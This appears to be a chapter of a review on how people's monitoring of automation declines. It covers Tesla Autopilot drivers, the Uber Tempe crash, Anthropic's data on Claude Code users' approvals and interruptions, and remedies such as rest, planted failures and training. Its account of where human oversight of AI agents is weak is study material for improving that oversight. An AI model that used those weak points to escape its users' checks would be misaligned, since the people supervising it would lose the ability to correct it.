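Many cars display a reminder when the driver seems inattentive. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system estimated attention from the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a reminder. Drivers who didn't respond got increasingly urgent alarms, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the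 trip.

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) reports that the participants drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, but the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%. Drivers also responded to the reminders faster.

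The video showed that as the month went on, drivers spent more of the time around each alert looking away from the road, doing something else or keeping both hands off the wheel. After an alert ended, they also took their hands off again sooner. A manufacturer that had only the record of alarms might mistakenly conclude that drivers were becoming more attentive. Drivers had learned to stop the alarm, usually by nudging the wheel, without learning to watch the road more. Vigilance devices on trains have a similar weakness.

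The number of reminders is a poor measure of inattention, since in about half the cases the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough. The escalations are also weak evidence, because there were only 72 in the month and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 that ended in a lockout. The change in behaviour around the alerts is therefore better evidence than either rate.

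### The death in Tempe

Professional supervisors can also stop watching on a familiar route. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The operator's job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. She had driven the route many times. She was alone because Uber had switched from two operators per vehicle to one some months earlier.

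The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the operator had failed to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency.

The operator's distraction throughout the trip looks more like a habit than a decline in vigilance, because a decline should have left her more attentive at the start. But a single crash can't show how the habit developed. She might have watched carefully on her early runs and relaxed as the vehicle kept performing well, or she might have used her phone from the first day. Finding out would require comparing her early runs with her later ones, and her runs with those of operators who never crashed. The case also doesn't prove that a second operator would have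 prevented the death, since people who share a monitoring task sometimes each do less of it.

### How experienced users supervise AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files or running programs. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent for programmers. By default it used to ask for permission before each action, but users could let it act without asking. They could also interrupt it while it worked. Anthropic reports that people spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, far more than the Volvo drivers spent with Pilot Assist.

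Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

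Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring actively. It also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step.

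Some interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in 5%, the user had changed the requirements. An increase in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% could therefore include many interruptions by people who were impatient or had changed their minds.

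Interruptions also replace some of the rejections that manual approval would have produced. The share of sessions with at least some manual approval falls by about 20 percentage points between new and experienced users, while interruptions rise by four per hundred turns. If beginners reject something in more than a fifth of their manually approved turns, the drop in rejections is larger than the rise in interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of permission requests. At that rate, a turn with eight requests would include at least one rejection about 22% of the time. So on tasks with many steps, experienced users could be intervening less overall even though they interrupt more. This assumes that turns are spread evenly across sessions and that everyone rejects requests at the same rate, which may not be true.

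The people with 750 sessions are also unusual. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and published in mid-February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more than most people from the beginning. Showing that experience changes people would require comparing the same users' early and late sessions.

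The agents were also improving. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may reasonably intervene less when there is less to correct. Differences in agent performance could also affect a comparison of new and experienced users if the two groups tend to use different models, or if experienced users know better which tasks suit the agents.

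### How much is a manual approval worth?

Giving up manual approval matters only if the approvals were catching errors. For the article on auto mode, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request on the screen. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the test was about.

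People who approved commands by hand rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic reports that the figure was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This is a change within a session, but it also helps interpret the change over months. If people who approve by hand let most dangerous commands through, an experienced user who switches to automatic approval may lose very little protection.

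Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose files were at risk. The decline within sessions is less certain than the low overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been approving quickly from the start.

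The rejection rate in ordinary use is harder to interpret. Users approved 97% of requests, which Anthropic thinks suggests that many click through by reflex, but a careful user would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work, which suggests that they give more thought to larger decisions. However, some of those rejected plans will have been sound, and the user simply preferred another one.

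In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), programmers said that how closely they monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, time and fatigue. They also cared whether an action could be undone and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. Risk and reversibility are good reasons to check some actions more closely than others, but the same person could also check everything less closely later that day because of fatigue.

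### Repeated tasks with a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* reports an experiment that shows whether people caught errors, which usage records don't, although it lasted only one session. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, failed the automatic checks for another, and for the third passed the checks despite a hidden defect. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, they saw how their solutions had actually performed.

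They fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. More than 90% did some extra checking in both rounds, and they were no more likely to do it in the second. But they recognised the defect in 54.3% of cases, up from 30.6%. People can evidently get better at supervising an agent without checking more often.

The feedback between the rounds may explain the improvement better than practice does. One participant thought he had done well on all three tasks, found out that he had failed one, and then suspected a trap in the later tasks. Users at work seldom get such feedback, and without it they could repeat the same inadequate check for months and count every undetected defect as a success.

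Participants' confidence was not a reliable guide to whether their work was correct. In 79% of the cases where they handed in a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In one task, the code added up charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the problem, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the hidden defect in 35 of 71 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

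A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When the hidden defect came in the next task, they fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The authors suggest that the renewed attention fades quickly. But people fixed about 39% of the defects that came before the visible failure, so if their attention had merely returned to normal, they should have done much better than 1 in 11. One correct result may have made them overconfident, or the six people in that group may have been less able or unlucky. The effect of an early failure lasted much longer in the life-support experiment, but those students only had to open known readings, not invent a test.

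Advanced Python programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden defects and beginners 16.7%, but participants who often used AI agents did no better than the others. This is some evidence against the idea that people learn where to intervene just by using agents a lot. However, participants rated how experienced they were themselves, and with only 36 of them, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience. The link with programming skill also makes fading skills more worrying. One person interviewed for the same paper said her coding was getting rusty because she generated everything with AI.

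### Do experienced users intervene better or look less?

Experienced users may be saving their attention for the turns that need it, or they may be looking less. Anthropic's data fit both readings. Suppose two users each supervise 100 turns, five of which contain a serious error, and each interrupts nine. The first user's interruptions stop four of the errors. The second user's stop one, and the other eight are for slow responses or changes of plan. Both have an interruption rate of 9%, but the second user lets four serious errors through and the first lets through one.

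The other evidence is mixed. Users push back on plans far more often than on single commands, which fits selective attention. The trend among the code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* fits reduced attention, though better code could also explain it. The drivers' behaviour also looks more like reduced attention, particularly around Tesla's reminders. A driver has to notice a hazard within seconds, but a programmer can often test code before releasing it and undo a mistake afterwards. Programmers can therefore look away for longer at less risk, so some decline in their step-by-step checking may be sensible.

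To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to know which errors occurred as well as what the user did. The table lists the changes to expect as a user gains experience with the same agent and tasks.

| Measurement | Intervening where it matters | Looking less |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors caught in time | Hold or rise | Fall |
| Trivial errors caught | May fall | Fall |
| Share of interruptions that stop a real error | Rises | Holds or falls |
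| Time between a serious error and the interruption | Holds or gets shorter | Gets longer |
| Serious errors that come to light only later | Hold or fall | Rise |

The number of serious errors caught matters most, and the swapped permission request is one way to measure it. Researchers could show each consenting user one harmless imitation of a dangerous command in their first weeks and another some months later, both in the user's own projects. If users catch 17% at first, detecting a fall to 10% would take about 370 people at each point, by the same calculation as for planted failures on a shift. That figure assumes different people are tested at each point.

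That test would miss users who have turned on automatic approval, since they never see the request. For them, the researchers would have to plant an error in the agent's work, in a copy of the project where it could do no damage, and record whether the user stopped the agent, found the error in review, or accepted it. They would also need to plant some trivial errors, because a user who lets those pass but catches the serious ones is doing what Anthropic describes.

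## What keeps checking effective over a long session?

Operators who check less because they are tired need a different remedy from those who check less because the automation has never failed. Some remedies make operators check more often without helping them catch more failures.

### Rest and a change of task

Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested whether people recover better by resting or by doing something else. Their 266 students watched a small oval flash on a screen every 1.2 seconds, and pressed a key when it appeared 25 millimetres from the centre instead of the usual 20. After nearly two minutes, one group rested for about the same time, while a message showed the time remaining. A second group looked for the letter O among Ds and backwards Ds, and a third continued with the ovals. Everyone then watched the ovals for another 53 seconds.

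Students who rested were slightly better afterwards at telling targets from non-targets, and their average score on the A' scale rose from 0.915 to 0.931. The average fell from 0.908 to 0.883 for students who worked continuously, and by almost as much, from 0.910 to 0.886, for those who had looked for letters. Responses slowed by 18 milliseconds with rest, 33 with the letter task and 70 with continuous work.

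A second experiment with 521 students doubled the length of each watch and added two memory tasks. Students had to briefly remember four letters in one task and the positions of three dots in the other.

| Activity during the interruption | A' just before | A' just after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | 4 ms slower |
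| Looking for the letter O | 0.867 | 0.871 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering positions | 0.863 | 0.853 | 18 ms slower |
| Watching the ovals | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 ms slower |

A' rose significantly only with rest and fell significantly only with continuous work. It had averaged 0.900 in the first block, so the students who rested seem to have recovered fully.

Helton and Russell think that keeping watch depletes particular mental resources, which recover when people stop using them. Remembering letters has the least in common with watching ovals, so they expected it to do less harm than any activity except rest. Two of the 120 possible orders of the five activities fit their theory, and the results came out in one of them. Helton and Russell put the probability of this happening by chance at 1.7%. That figure overstates the support for their theory, because almost anyone would expect rest to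 come first and continuous work last. Two of the six possible orders of the other three tasks fit the theory, so a guess would succeed one time in three.

The results are evidence against the idea that boredom alone causes the decline, since a countdown is hardly more interesting than a memory task. But rest also leaves people free to think about whatever they like, which opportunity-cost models predict should help. Because A' can change when only the criterion does, the rested students' results may also partly reflect a greater readiness to report a target, which mammogram readers seem to show after a break.

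The whole test lasted about four minutes in the first experiment and seven in the second, so neither can show how much rest an operator needs after three hours. Over an hour of baggage screening, breaks made no difference to detection. These students also did not supervise any automation. Perhaps the most useful lesson for a control room is that people should know when their break will end. Helton and Russell point out that waiting for a break of unknown length to end can become a vigil. An operator who has to listen for an alarm during lunch may get little rest.

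### Taking over for ten minutes

Giving people an automated task back for a while can help when they have stopped attending to it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). They ran three half-hour sessions with the flight simulation from the 1993 experiments, in which people did two tasks by hand while an automated routine missed some engine malfunctions. Halfway through, one group had to watch the engines without the routine for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been catching too few of the routine's failures had to do this. The routine stayed on throughout for everyone else.

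All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. Both groups that had a manual period caught significantly more failures after it than before. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects early papers by the same research group, with figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Detection averaged about 35% before the manual period and 62% after it. In the first ten minutes after the manual period ended, people who had taken manual control caught about 60% of the failures, compared with roughly 30% in the control group.

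The advantage then shrank over the remaining blocks. In a two-hour follow-up experiment, people took over twice, with 20 minutes of automation in between, and detection stayed above its original level. Experienced pilots also benefited from taking over, although they caught more failures to begin with.

This is better evidence than a rise in checks would be, because people caught more failures. But the experiment with the 35% and 62% figures had only 18 participants across three groups, and the routine failed much more often than most real automation would.

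It is unclear why taking over helped. Recovery from tiredness is an unlikely reason, because people had more work during those ten minutes. They may have got back into the habit of looking at the engine display. They also had to find malfunctions that the automation would otherwise have dealt with, so they may have come to expect malfunctions more often, as people do after training with frequent signals.

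Taking over too often could hurt performance. In another experiment Morrison included, people seemed to do worse the more often a tracking task switched between automatic and manual control, though the analysis was preliminary. Some plants have no safe way to let a person take over for practice and would need a simulator.

### Training with an aid that fails

People can also learn before a shift that the automation makes mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 23 engineering students on a version of the simulated life-support system, with an automated aid that raised the alarm and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

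The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The students who had seen those misses had also opened more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14 for the others.

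When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% failing to notice. These percentages are rough because each group had only about ten students. The students without the special training seem to have learned from the first miss, but an operator would do better to learn this lesson in training than during a real emergency.

The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students followed its advice. Students who had seen the aid miss faults in training did no better than the rest. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong advice had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

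Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. The students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system more while the aid was silent. People apparently learn to distrust one function without distrusting the whole system, so training should include each important kind of failure.

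The benefit of seeing an early failure may not last through a long session. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had seen one were still checking more after two hours, but 2 of 22 then followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 3 of 22 who had not. Among students who worked for only half an hour, the figures were 0 of 22 and 6 of 22. These numbers are too small to show that the benefit faded, but the evidence that students who had seen an early failure still caught more failures after two hours is very weak. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training can't prevent people from relying too much on automated advice.

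### Planting failures during the shift

Planted failures could extend this training into the working day, as planted threats do for airport screeners. They should help most when an operator has come to believe that checks never find anything. The airport studies can't show how much planted threats help, because all the screeners received them.

The simple model of when a check is worth making gives a rough idea of how many planted failures an operator would need. Suppose the operator treats planted failures like real ones, and missing a failure is as bad as making 100 checks. Checking then remains worthwhile if there is one planted failure in every hundred chambers and the first comes within the first 80. At the pace of the simulated chemical plant, that is about one every 33 minutes.

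If planted failures make people expect more faults, people may also raise more false alarms. Suppose planted failures increase an operator's hit rate from 67% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%, with little change in sensitivity. If one chamber in 10,000 has a real fault, the operator raises nearly 4,000 extra false alarms for every extra real fault caught. That might be acceptable if each false alarm takes ten seconds to check, but not if each one shuts down the plant.

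Planted failures can also make people distrust reliable automation. The students who supervised simulated aircraft with unreliable automation rejected some of its good advice. Software could limit this problem by revealing each test as soon as the operator responds, as it does at airports. But if 99 failures in 100 are tests, an operator who finds a real one will probably assume it is another test. Operators should therefore have to respond to tests and real failures in the same way.

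Operators may also learn to recognise the tests. If every planted failure begins with a sudden jump in a reading, an operator can catch all of them and still overlook a slow drift. The operator's score would then rise with practice at the test even though monitoring had not improved. Varying the planted failures would help and also avoid the narrow learning that Bahner and colleagues found.

### Monitoring the operator's alertness

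Another approach is to detect when the operator's state is getting worse and change the work or sound an alert. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues studied a system that used the brain's electrical activity to switch a tracking task between automatic and manual control while participants monitored a separate automated system for failures. Switching the tracking task changes how much other work people have, so it could help with overload or underload, but it gives them no new reason to doubt the automation they are monitoring.

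Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) examined whether workload, fatigue and trust could predict how well people detect conflicts between aircraft after automation fails in simulated air traffic control. If the predictions were good enough, a system could return work to the operator before performance drops. They would have to be based on changes within each person, because someone who always feels tired may still perform better than someone who never does.

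Alertness is also only part of vigilance, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that both too much and too little arousal can harm performance. A device that measures arousal might detect that an operator is falling asleep but miss one who is wide awake and absorbed in ordering chemicals.

False alerts would be a problem too. Suppose an operator is drowsy for 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A device that recognises 80% of the drowsy minutes and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag about 19 minutes correctly and 46 wrongly, so the operator would soon have good reason to ignore it.

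Simple prompts don't require measuring alertness, but people can learn to satisfy them without paying attention, as Tesla drivers did by nudging the wheel. A prompt would be harder to satisfy by habit if it asked whether the current readings supported the automation's diagnosis. But if the answer were always yes, people would learn to give it without looking, so these prompts would also need some planted errors.

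### Why a remedy can miss the cause

Suppose an operator has checked 80 chambers, found no errors and decided that further checks aren't worth the effort. A break may make checking feel easier, but it gives the operator no new evidence about the automation, so their estimate of the risk stays the same. If that estimate is too low, they will soon stop checking again.

A planted failure can convince an exhausted operator that the automation sometimes fails, but the operator may then open every reading without taking any of them in. Giving an operator in that state manual control could be more dangerous than leaving the automation in control.

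Having a second person monitor the automation helps less if both people get tired at the same time. Suppose each person catches 90% of failures when alert and 30% when drowsy, is drowsy for half of the shift, and misses failures independently of the other within each state. If one is always alert while the other is drowsy, together they catch 93%. If both are drowsy during the same hours, they catch 75% over the whole shift and only 51% during those hours.

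Staggering the two monitors' starting times and breaks could reduce the danger from fatigue. But even rested monitors may check less if each relies on the other. The prospect of individual feedback, which worked in Cymek's experiments, is a better remedy for that.
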